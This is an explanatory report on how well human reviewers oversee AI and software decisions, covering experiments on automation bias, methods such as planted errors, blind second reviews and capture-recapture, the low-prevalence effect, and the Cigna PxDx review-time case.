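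The researchers first had 528 members of the public do arithmetic for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used these people as the job and loan applicants and trained the AI on their results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality to predict performance, and a "fair" version did not. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI.

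No pair had a right answer in terms of fairness, so the researchers couldn't count errors case by case. Instead, they used a regression to estimate how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of selection when age, education, income and interview score were the same. A regression can detect discrimination across thousands of choices even if each one looks defensible.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who had the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who had the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

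Yet participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, and EU Policy Lab (2024), a team at the same research centre, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both descriptions are fair for individual choices but misleading for the overall pattern, because advice that people mostly ignored still reversed the direction of the gender bias. An employer who looked only at how often its staff departed from the software's recommendations would see a lot of apparently independent judgement.

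The professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic AI. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, not for being fair, and most participants would have earned more by following the AI in every pair. The experiment shows that people who are told about a bias don't necessarily correct it when their incentives don't reward doing so. It's weaker evidence about reviewers whose main duty is to stop discrimination. In later interviews, 13 of the participants said much the same about their jobs: they saw themselves as representing their employer, didn't want to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI.

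### What the average experiment finds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. It compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

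*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with AI agents that search for new experiments, screen them and extract the numbers with minimal human involvement. Its estimate is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Two more years of research have therefore not reversed the finding. The new estimate isn't evidence that combinations have become worse, because the two intervals overlap a good deal.

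Whether −0.23 counts as a failure depends on what an organisation would otherwise do. The better of the human and the AI is a demanding benchmark, and an organisation may not know in advance which one is better. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that where AI exceeds human expertise, joint decisions may be slightly better than human decisions but tend to be less accurate than the AI's. Giving clerks an AI assistant may therefore improve an office's decisions, but adding clerks to check an AI already in use may make them worse. Schlicker and colleagues propose two corresponding tests of success: oversight should either beat the AI alone or at least not fall below what people achieve without the AI. The physicians in their study did not beat the AI while it was reliable, and they fell below what people achieve without it once it was unreliable.

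That second failure differs from the average result. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance when people alone outperformed the AI and reduced it when the AI alone outperformed people. The break-even condition predicts the losses. The gains presumably require people to have some idea that their own judgement is better. The physicians in the heart-sound study had been told that the AI was better, and most didn't notice when that stopped being true. The two results are compatible if people can use a weak system well when they know it is weak.

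Many of these experiments also study more than review. In some, the person does part of the task or treats the AI as one source among several, so the average is only a rough guide to how well people check finished decisions.

### Judging first, explanations and warnings

In the heart-sound study, having physicians record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not work as a remedy for automation bias. It was a natural remedy to try, because a reviewer who has already examined the evidence should be less likely to anchor on the AI's answer and should have their own judgement to compare it with. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between physicians who judged first and those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who judged first caught 52 per cent of the errors, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer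 first.

Chance could plausibly explain the difference of 12.5 percentage points. With 24 physicians in each group and widely scattered scores, its standard error is about 7 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, and better evidence that it has no large benefit in this kind of task. Schlicker and colleagues think judging first might work better with training, more information about the patient, or in other tasks such as reading images.

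A weakness of the arrangement is that it lets people abandon their first answer. The physicians in the judge-first group gave more accurate answers at first than they did after changing them. A hospital could require a reason for each change or send disagreements to a third person, but the experiment tested neither option.

First answers are useful to an organisation even if they don't help the reviewer. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time without help, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with an AI that is 90 per cent accurate in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26 per cent of cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60 per cent, she will disagree in 44 per cent. Over ten recordings, her disagreements would rise from roughly three to four, which she could easily overlook. Across 24 physicians reviewing ten recordings each, they would rise from about 62 to 106,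 and a hospital that stored the first answers would notice at once. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

Explanations have not done much better. In the discrimination experiment, the screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic of each applicant, so participants could see that the generic AI was marking women down. They followed it as readily as the fair one. Because everyone who received advice also received these grades, the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without them. Benk and Miller tested advice with and without explanations in their word puzzles, and the explanations did not significantly improve sensitivity.

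There is also little evidence that trying to influence reviewers' attitudes beforehand helps. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, prepared four groups of radiologists in different ways meant to shape their attitude to AI and found no significant difference between the groups. A pilot may be too small to detect a modest benefit. The study did find a strong association between the AI's suggestions and the radiologists' decisions.

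Feedback to reviewers is largely untested in these experiments. Participants in the discrimination study complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The recommendation is sensible, but it is based on the interviews, and the experiment did not test it.

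### Error rates chosen by the experimenter

Experiments on errors need many of them. In the second part of Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, as were 28 of the 60 in the British mammography study and half in the heart-sound study. A bank whose software is wrong 2 per cent of the time can't assume that the results apply to its own cases.

Whether the radiologists' review improves on the suggestions depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. The very experienced group were right 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Assuming these percentages come from the set with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, their overall accuracy was about 71 per cent, slightly better than the 70 per cent for the suggestions alone. If only 5 per cent of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved in the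 same way, they would have been right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the suggestions. At these rates, their review improves on the suggestions only if more than about 28 per cent of the suggestions are wrong.

The scoring rule exaggerates this problem because it counts a radiologist as wrong for choosing the category next to the right one, even if the patient's treatment would be the same. The simulation with trainee doctors instead grouped categories by what they meant for the patient's care. Under that rule, some of the false overrides in the 2023 study would probably no longer count as false.

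Radiologists would probably also behave differently if errors were rare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists in the 2023 study were reacting to a simulated product, and it cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. Once they had learned to trust a reliable system, they would reject fewer right suggestions and probably miss more wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long use of an accurate system may increase trust while eroding the skills needed to check it. A session of 40 recordings is too short to show either change.

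Other differences between the laboratory and the workplace could make oversight at work better or worse than in these experiments. The physicians had no patient to examine and no vital signs to consult, and the professionals in the discrimination study had only a few euros at stake. People responsible for a real patient or a real loan might take more care, but they would also face fatigue, interruptions and time pressure. The physicians in the heart-sound study wore good headphones in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, yet they still accepted about four in ten of the wrong answers in the last block.

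## Testing reviewers with planted errors and independent second reviews

A bank can test its analysts with planted errors, which are decisions it knows are wrong and puts into the ordinary review queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Knowing the right answers was also the main advantage of the experiment with 40 heart sounds, but that experiment can't show how many wrong closures the bank's own analysts catch.

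### Planting wrong closures in the alert queue

The bank first needs wrong decisions that look real. An old alert that investigators rightly referred works better than an invented customer, because an analyst who searches public sources will find no trace of someone invented. The bank keeps the account history as it stood, moves the dates forward and attaches a draft giving reasons to close the alert. The draft should contain the kind of mistake the software really makes, ideally modelled on errors from past samples. One draft might misstate the customer's turnover and another might omit the outgoing transfers. Two or three experienced investigators then judge each case without the draft, and the bank uses only cases that they agree should not be closed.

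The planted alerts enter the queue at random times and look like the rest. A safeguard intercepts the analyst's verdict, so approving the draft does not close a case and rejecting it does not start a report to the authorities. The bank records whether she objected, why, and how long she took. The reason matters because an analyst who rejects a draft over a misspelt name has not caught the missing transfers. The time helps explain a miss. If she approved the draft after twenty seconds, she probably skimmed it, but if she took twenty minutes, she may have seen the transfers but not understood them. Afterwards the bank removes the planted alerts from its case records and coverage figures.

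If analysts catch 26 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 65 per cent. With p for that share, n for the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval:

*[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

The interval here runs from about 50 to 78 per cent, so the analysts may be missing anywhere from half of the errors to fewer than a quarter of them.

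Planted errors can't measure the false-override rate, because reviewers should object to every one. To measure that rate, a senior colleague can check the analysts' objections to ordinary alerts and count the unfounded ones.

### False threats at airport security

Airports have the best-documented version of this test. Security screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags, which almost never contain real bombs or guns. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon with the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener reports the weapon, and reveals that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work.

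Screeners usually score well at spotting planted test images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite earlier averages of about 80 to 90 per cent and found 88 per cent at the European airport they studied. To assess whether the test images looked real, they drew 600 from the airport's machines and had 51 of its screeners rate them, with at least 12 rating each image.

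After correcting for oversampling missed images, they found that 24 per cent of the images contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Another common fault was an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Overall, 34 per cent of the images had at least one of these problems. The share was 65 per cent where the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent where it had used a closed bag.

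Unrealistic images can inflate the score, because a screener may recognise the test instead of the weapon. This effect is limited, because even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, an overall score of 88 per cent would mean that they caught about 82 per cent of the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that screeners might learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons, which would make them worse at the job while their scores stayed high.

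Realistic images can still differ from the threats attackers bring. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. That figure may come from a very different kind of test, but the gap between it and scores on projected images is a good reason not to treat those scores as the catch rate for real threats.

### Why people miss rare targets

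Wolfe and co-authors showed in a simulated baggage search that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, raising their threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift was larger in experiments that told participants after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they were repeatedly told that no target had been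 present. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction of the shift is hard to doubt.

All of these experiments involved searching images, which is different from reading an account history. Still, it would be surprising if an analyst were unaffected when 98 of every 100 drafts she reviews are right.

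Planting errors makes them more common, which can improve the performance that the bank is trying to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T among shapes like the letter L. A tenth of the ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 planted trials to 250 ordinary ones, each followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets that the students found. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

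The improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both a T and an O and every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. In a similar experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the target planted most often but did not inspect more items overall, which may explain the result. A bank that always plants drafts with wrong turnover figures may therefore make its analysts better at checking turnover but no better at noticing missing transfers. The measured catch rate would then rise faster than the catch rate for all errors.

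Reviewers who catch more errors may also raise more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but false alarms were already very rare in their tasks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and co-authors tried seven remedies and only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection. That remedy also increased false alarms. When only 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, even a small rise in the false-override rate can cancel the gain.

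### How many errors to plant

A bank learns little from planting only a few errors, but planting many changes how vigilant its analysts are. The table shows both effects for a month of 10,000 alerts, 200 of them wrong, with analysts who catch 65 per cent of the planted errors.

| Errors planted | Share of the queue that is wrong | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | – |
| 20 | 2.2% | 43% to 82% |
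| 40 | 2.4% | 50% to 78% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 60% to 70% |

Forty planted errors hardly alter a queue this large. In a smaller queue of 300 alerts with 6 wrong decisions, they would raise the share of wrong decisions from 2 to 13.5 per cent and noticeably change the analysts' job.

The bank can plant a few errors every month and pool the results. Planting 40 a month for ten months gives the precision of the last row with the vigilance of the third, although the pooled result averages over any changes in staff or software. Planting errors continuously also makes any extra vigilance part of normal work, so the measured rate describes the review that customers actually get. A one-off test with hundreds of planted errors measures attention that may fade when the test ends.

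### A blind second review

Planted errors only test reviewers on the kinds of mistakes the bank expects. A blind second review uses the software's real errors instead. A more experienced investigator, with more time for each alert, reviews the alert from the original files without seeing the software's proposal or the first analyst's verdict. A third person settles any disagreement between the two reviewers.

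Because errors are rare, the choice of cases for second review matters. In the earlier example, analysts reviewed all 10,000 alerts, objected to 138 and were right about 40 of them. The investigator re-examines all 138, mixed with 500 drawn at random from the 9,862 that the analysts accepted, so that she can't tell which ones they objected to. If she finds 8 errors among the 500, the estimated number of missed errors is 8 ÷ 500 × 9,862, or about 158. The analysts' catch rate is then 40 ÷ (40 + 158), or about 20 per cent. The interval is wide, from about 11 to 37 per cent, because the estimate is based on only 8 missed errors.

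Comparing the two methods shows whether the planted errors resemble the real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, proposes a ratio for this:

*Coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted independently*

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer is no more likely to miss the system's own errors than planted ones. If analysts miss 35 per cent of planted errors and the second review shows that they miss 60 per cent of the software's own, the ratio is about 1.7. Either the planted errors are too easy to spot or the analysts tend to be fooled by the same things as the software. The ratio doesn't show which, but in both cases the 65 per cent catch rate for planted errors overstates how well the analysts catch the software's errors.

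A second reader can also serve as a permanent safeguard, but the evidence for this is mixed. Becker and colleagues note that studies conflict on whether double reading reduces the rare-target effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases against double screening in a breast-screening task and found that they did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A bank that wants to catch more errors therefore has no clear reason to prefer planted cases to a second reader. Planted cases do make the catch rate easier to measure, because the bank knows the answer to each one before anyone reviews it.

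### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Even experienced investigators miss some errors, and in the cervical-smear laboratories, weak second readers made the first readers look more accurate than they were. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed.

Two reviewers independently check the same batch, and a third person confirms what they find. The first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 25, including 15 that both found. The first reviewer found 15 of the second's 25, which suggests a catch rate of 60 per cent. If her 30 finds are 60 per cent of all the errors, there are 50 in total:

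*Estimated errors = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both*

Together the reviewers found 40 different errors, so about 10 remain. Because of chance alone, the total number of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Shared automation bias breaks this assumption. Suppose the batch contains another 50 errors, in drafts so persuasive that both reviewers accept them all. The counts of 30, 25 and 15 stay the same, so the method still estimates 10 missed errors, but the reviewers have missed 60 and the first reviewer's true catch rate is 30 per cent.

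Hiding the drafts from both reviewers removes this cause, but some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Errors in visual search* found that people looking at images missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so they would often find them on a second look, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. Capture–recapture should therefore work tolerably for careless slips but undercount subtle errors, so its estimate is best read as a minimum.

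Planted errors can partly check whether two reviewers miss errors independently. If one misses 14 of 40 planted errors and the other misses 8, independent misses would overlap on about 3. If both miss the same 7, their misses clearly overlap more than chance would explain, and the capture–recapture estimate of the number of real errors is probably too low.

### When experts disagree about what is wrong

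All of these methods need someone to judge which decisions are wrong. Chen and colleagues audited AI decisions about patients and had 10 annotators with clinical backgrounds rate the same 50 errors. The annotators' agreement on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm was only 0.16 after correcting for chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a safety rate is relative to a stated standard, and that auditors should report whose standard they used.

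A planted-error test has the same limit. Perhaps the investigators all agreed that 30 of the 40 planted cases were errors, and the bank included the other 10 on a majority vote. The analysts catch 22 of the 30 clear errors, or 73 per cent, and 4 of the 10 disputed ones. The second figure hardly measures skill, since an analyst who accepted a disputed closure agreed with some of the investigators. Reporting the two groups separately is more honest than reporting a combined 65 per cent. Dropping the disputed cases makes the correct answers more certain, but it tends to leave the easier errors, so the analysts will look better at catching errors than they are.

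The EDPS advises organisations to record how often reviewers agree, but raw agreement is misleading when objections are rare. Two analysts who each object to 2 per cent of alerts at random would agree on 96 per cent of them without reading any. A chance-corrected measure of their agreement, such as the one Chen and colleagues report, would be zero.

### Testing analysts without the software

A low catch rate may mean that analysts lack the skill to recognise the error, or that they have the skill but rely on the draft. The bank can distinguish between these explanations by occasionally giving analysts alerts with the full files and no proposal.

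Suppose analysts wrongly close 6 of 40 suspicious alerts when they work without a draft, and 14 of 40 similar alerts when a draft recommends closure. They recognise 85 per cent without a draft and 65 per cent with one. The 20-point gap suggests that the drafts are leading them to wrong answers, and more training in laundering techniques would probably not close it. If they had scored 65 per cent both times, training would be a better place to start. With 40 cases in each group, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 37 points, so the bank should repeat the test before it redesigns anything. It should also assign cases to the two groups at random, or one group may be harder.

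Unaided tests matter more as time passes, because analysts who always start from a draft may lose their skills, and the bank may not notice until the software fails. Ghanem recommends scheduling unaided work for this reason. Unaided work differs from asking analysts to record an opinion before they see the draft, which did not clearly improve physicians' final answers in the heart-sound study.

### Proposals from 2026 and the EDPS checklist

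Several recent documents recommend tests of this kind for people who supervise AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called habituation testing. The paper is a working draft, and its first author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. In habituation testing, a firm periodically inserts harmless but materially wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect and measures how many the reviewers catch. The result helps to decide how autonomous a system is in practice. If people approve its proposals by reflex, the draft would classify the system as one that handles whole tasks alone, even if its settings require approval for every important action.

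| | Planted errors | Work without the software | Comparison between judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS checklist | Regular "anomaly injections", with accuracy and speed recorded | Periodic tests | Independent second reviewer for high-stakes decisions; rates of agreement |
| Ghanem | Catch rate over time | Catch rate on planted faults | Share of decisions with an opinion recorded first; rate of disagreement with the system |
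| Hsu and colleagues | Catch rate on intercepted proposals | – | Quality of a sample of reviews |

Unlike the other two, the EDPS recommends injections only when they neither harm the reviewer's performance nor affect individuals. The letter-search experiments are somewhat reassuring about performance, because people did not become significantly worse at finding the target that the researchers never planted. But planted cases also take time from real ones, and a hospital should be much more reluctant than a bank to put them into an urgent queue.

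None of these documents gives evidence that the test works in an office. The EDPS checklist does not specify how many errors to plant or what score counts as passing. Ghanem presents the paper's main claims as hypotheses still to be tested, and Hsu and colleagues describe a protocol without reporting results. The empirical evidence comes from airports, which have used projected threats in daily work, and from laboratory search experiments. It shows that organisations can run planted tests continuously and that planting can improve detection of similar targets. It is still unclear whether a reviewer's score on planted alerts or loan files predicts how many real errors she catches. A bank that also runs blind second reviews could help answer that question.

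### Deception, blame and cost

Staff may reasonably object to an employer that feeds them false cases. The bank can avoid most of the deception by telling analysts that it plants errors, why it does so and how it uses the results, while keeping the timing and the cases secret. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit of planting mainly to people's belief that targets are more common, so analysts who know about the programme will probably look harder. This does not distort the estimate if the programme is permanent.

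Using the scores to punish individuals is harder to defend. If eight analysts share forty planted errors, each gets five. For an analyst who catches three of the five, the confidence interval runs from 23 to 88 per cent, too wide to distinguish a careless reviewer from an excellent one. Airports can test much more often, because software creates each case instantly. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, each threat image appeared an average of 376 times in a year. A bank should use its results to judge the review process, including the time allowed and the design of the screen. The EDPS checklist similarly calls for a search for root causes after failures, "not scapegoating".

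The staff time needed to plant errors depends mostly on how long a convincing case takes to build. If each one takes two hours of an investigator's time and twenty minutes of an analyst's, 40 planted errors take about 93 hours. The blind second review of 638 alerts would take about 213 hours at twenty minutes each. Reusing cases saves time until analysts start to recognise them. A small team without the hours to do either every month could plant ten errors a month and run the second review once a year, but it would need most of a year to learn its catch rate with any precision.

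## Review times, override rates and other traces in live systems

Planting errors and repeating reviews takes staff time that a bank may not have, but its case-management system already records when an analyst opened an alert, what she changed and when she closed it. These records cover every alert, including those handled when no test was running. They don't show whether the analyst decided correctly, so it is easier to use them to disprove a claim about how analysts work than to confirm one.

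### Time per case

Suppose a bank's four analysts have a total of 480 hours a month to review alerts. If there are 10,000 alerts, they have about 173 seconds for each (480 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000). If the number of alerts triples the next month and the bank hires nobody, they have about 58 seconds for each. Review coverage is 100 per cent in both months as long as they clear the queue.

The bank can compare these figures with the work that its procedures prescribe. It asks experienced investigators to do a full review as quickly as they can and takes the fastest time as the minimum. Then:

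*Largest share of cases that could have had a full review = review hours × 3,600 ÷ (cases × minimum seconds per case)*

If a full review takes at least ten minutes, the analysts could have given one to at most 29 per cent of the 10,000 alerts, and to fewer than 10 per cent after the volume tripled. Even these figures are too high unless the analysts spent no time on the other alerts. The bank also has to measure the minimum again if new software shortens a full review, for example by gathering the customer's history automatically.

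An average review time can hide very different ways of working. Analysts who spend ten minutes on each of 2,500 alerts and thirty seconds on each of the other 7,500 have the same average as analysts who spend about 173 seconds on every alert. The first team may be working sensibly if it picks the right 2,500 for longer review. The bank therefore needs the whole distribution of times, broken down by type of alert.

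A long review time is poor evidence of a thorough review. A bank analyst checking alerts may have answered the phone, waited for a slow database, or read everything without understanding it. She can also inflate her review times by leaving alerts open. If she opens ten at nine o'clock and closes them all at ten, a simple log records an hour's review for each. The bank can detect this by adding up the logged times, which here come to ten hours of review in one hour of work.

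### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

A much-cited figure for review time comes from a March 2023 report by two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, on a process at the insurer Cigna called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is not, a company doctor signs a refusal to pay. According to internal documents obtained by the reporters, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting fifty refusals took about ten seconds.

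At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure, if accurate, rules out a review of medical records. But a doctor could still average 1.2 seconds per claim by spending a minute looking down a list of fifty claims for the same test, confirming that none has an approved diagnosis, and submitting them together.

Cigna calls the number inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their cases, but does not offer a different average. The company says its doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

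The number of rejected claims gives a rough check on review time that does not depend on the 1.2-second figure. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a Cigna scorecard that ProPublica described. If she spent 350 hours in those months on nothing else, she had about ten seconds for each claim. A minute for each would have taken more than 2,000 hours. This check depends on the count being accurate, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the scorecard's numbers.

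None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. Cigna (2023) said in a statement that it used PxDx to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna put the number at about 50 and added that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through the process. That percentage helps show whether PxDx mainly approves or refuses claims, but not how carefully doctors examined the other 6 per cent. Cigna also stresses that the review takes place after treatment, but a refusal of payment took effect only once a doctor had signed it. For refusals, the review was therefore pre-approval, with a pre-effect coverage of 1.0.

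Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that three of the six named plaintiffs could not challenge the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that the company had sent none for their claims, and those three plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The order allowed some of the other plaintiffs to proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

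The judge did not decide how long the doctors had spent, because a court considering such a motion generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. One more plaintiff left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, so two remain. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class. The 1.2 seconds is still an allegation in this lawsuit, though those documents may eventually show what the doctors opened and for how long.

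### Approvals per reviewer-hour

Approvals per reviewer-hour is the inverse of review time. The four analysts approve or reject about 21 alerts an hour at the original volume and 63 after it triples. When coverage is always 1.0, Prove AI recommends starting with this figure and comparing it with the depth of review that the control description implies. If the description calls for an independent evaluation of each alert but the queue clears at ninety seconds an alert, the description and the recorded pace probably can't both be accurate. This can happen without anyone lying, because different people may have written the description and set the staffing level, with nobody responsible for comparing the two.

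An analyst can inflate screen times by leaving alerts open, but this doesn't affect the hourly rate if the hours come from staff rotas. The bank then has to exclude meetings, training and other duties from those hours, or the review will look slower and more careful than it was. Following the EDPS checklist would make the hours easier to count, because it asks organisations not to give reviewers other tasks while they are overseeing a system. It also calls for a maximum workload per shift, which prevents the worst overload, but a reviewer with a limit of 100 cases can still approve them all in the first few hours of the shift.

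Speed becomes a less reliable indicator when managers reward it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a different kind of review at Cigna, in which doctors judged requests that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. The draft decision came from a nurse instead of software, but the doctor faced the same choice between accepting it and investigating. A monthly dashboard gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance). Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, a former medical director there, and others said it was the most time doctors were supposed to take.

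The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage that one of Day's managers treated as her productivity. The reporters found a formula that reproduced this percentage for 87 per cent of the doctors listed:

*Score = total of (cases × handle time) ÷ hours worked*

Under this formula, a doctor who spent every working minute on prior authorisations and took six minutes over each would score 4 ÷ 6, or 67 per cent. Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required at least 70 per cent and warned that she could lose her job. Even working without a break, she would have had to average 5.7 minutes or less a case to reach that score on prior authorisations alone.

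The formula does not measure whether the decisions were right. In one case, Day noticed that a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient's injury was to the hip. Catching that error took time and could only lower her score. She told her managers that the metrics did not measure quality, and said that nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions.

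Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate. It denied tying pay to handle times and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. The documents support Day's account of what the company counted, but they can't show how many wrong refusals the pressure caused.

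A hurried reviewer is likely to favour whichever verdict takes less work. Cigna argued that approving a request is much quicker than refusing it, but a former Cigna doctor said refusing was far quicker because the nurses supplied the wording. An organisation can settle such a dispute by logging review times separately for each verdict. If rejecting a draft takes ten minutes and accepting it takes one, an analyst who is behind schedule has a reason to accept it even if she is suspicious of it.

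### Override rates

The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is a popular indicator because a rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping. But, as the flagged-share formula showed, very different reviewers can produce the same figure. In the main example, with 10,000 decisions and a base error rate of 2 per cent, each of these reviewers overrides 138 decisions, or about 1.4 per cent:

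| Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.41% | 0 | 138 | 338 |
| 20% | 1% | 40 | 98 | 258 |
| 69% | 0% | 138 | 0 | 62 |

The third reviewer removes more than two-thirds of the software's errors, while the first only adds errors.

If the bank has estimated the base error rate from a random sample, a low override rate does rule something out. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than she overrides, so:

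*Catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ base error rate*

If the software gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, a reviewer who overrides 0.5 per cent of all decisions catches at most a quarter of the errors. If it gets only 0.5 per cent wrong, a reviewer with the same override rate could be catching every error. A low override rate is therefore alarming only when there is independent evidence that the software's error rate is higher.

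High override rates are just as hard to interpret. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator for oversight, but warns that a system that needs frequent intervention is badly designed and should not be in use. A rate of 15 per cent could therefore come from attentive reviewers, poor software or both. It could also come from reviewers who wrongly distrust good software.

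Setting a target for the override rate would make it a worse indicator. Suppose an analyst has been approving every draft decision, and her manager tells her to override at least 2 per cent. She picks 200 of the 10,000 alerts at random and rejects the drafts. On average, 4 of those drafts were wrong and 196 were right, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 392. A more careful analyst could meet the target by overriding decisions that hardly matter. If managers instead treat overrides as a nuisance, analysts can keep the rate low by accepting doubtful drafts.

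### Checking overrides against outcomes

To separate the reviewers in the table, the bank needs to know how many of their overrides were right. The share is zero for the first reviewer, 29 per cent for the second and 100 per cent for the third. Combined with the base error rate, it gives the catch rate:

*Catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that were right ÷ base error rate*

For the second reviewer, this is 0.0138 × 0.29 ÷ 0.02, or 20 per cent. The calculation requires carefully checking only 138 decisions, plus the random sample used to estimate the base error rate.

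Later events sometimes show whether an override was right. If a reviewer at a bank approves a loan that the software would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether the applicant repaid. But if she refuses a loan that the software proposed, the applicant never has the chance to repay, so the bank cannot use repayment to check her decision. Experienced staff can instead judge a sample of these refusals from the original files, as in a blind second review.

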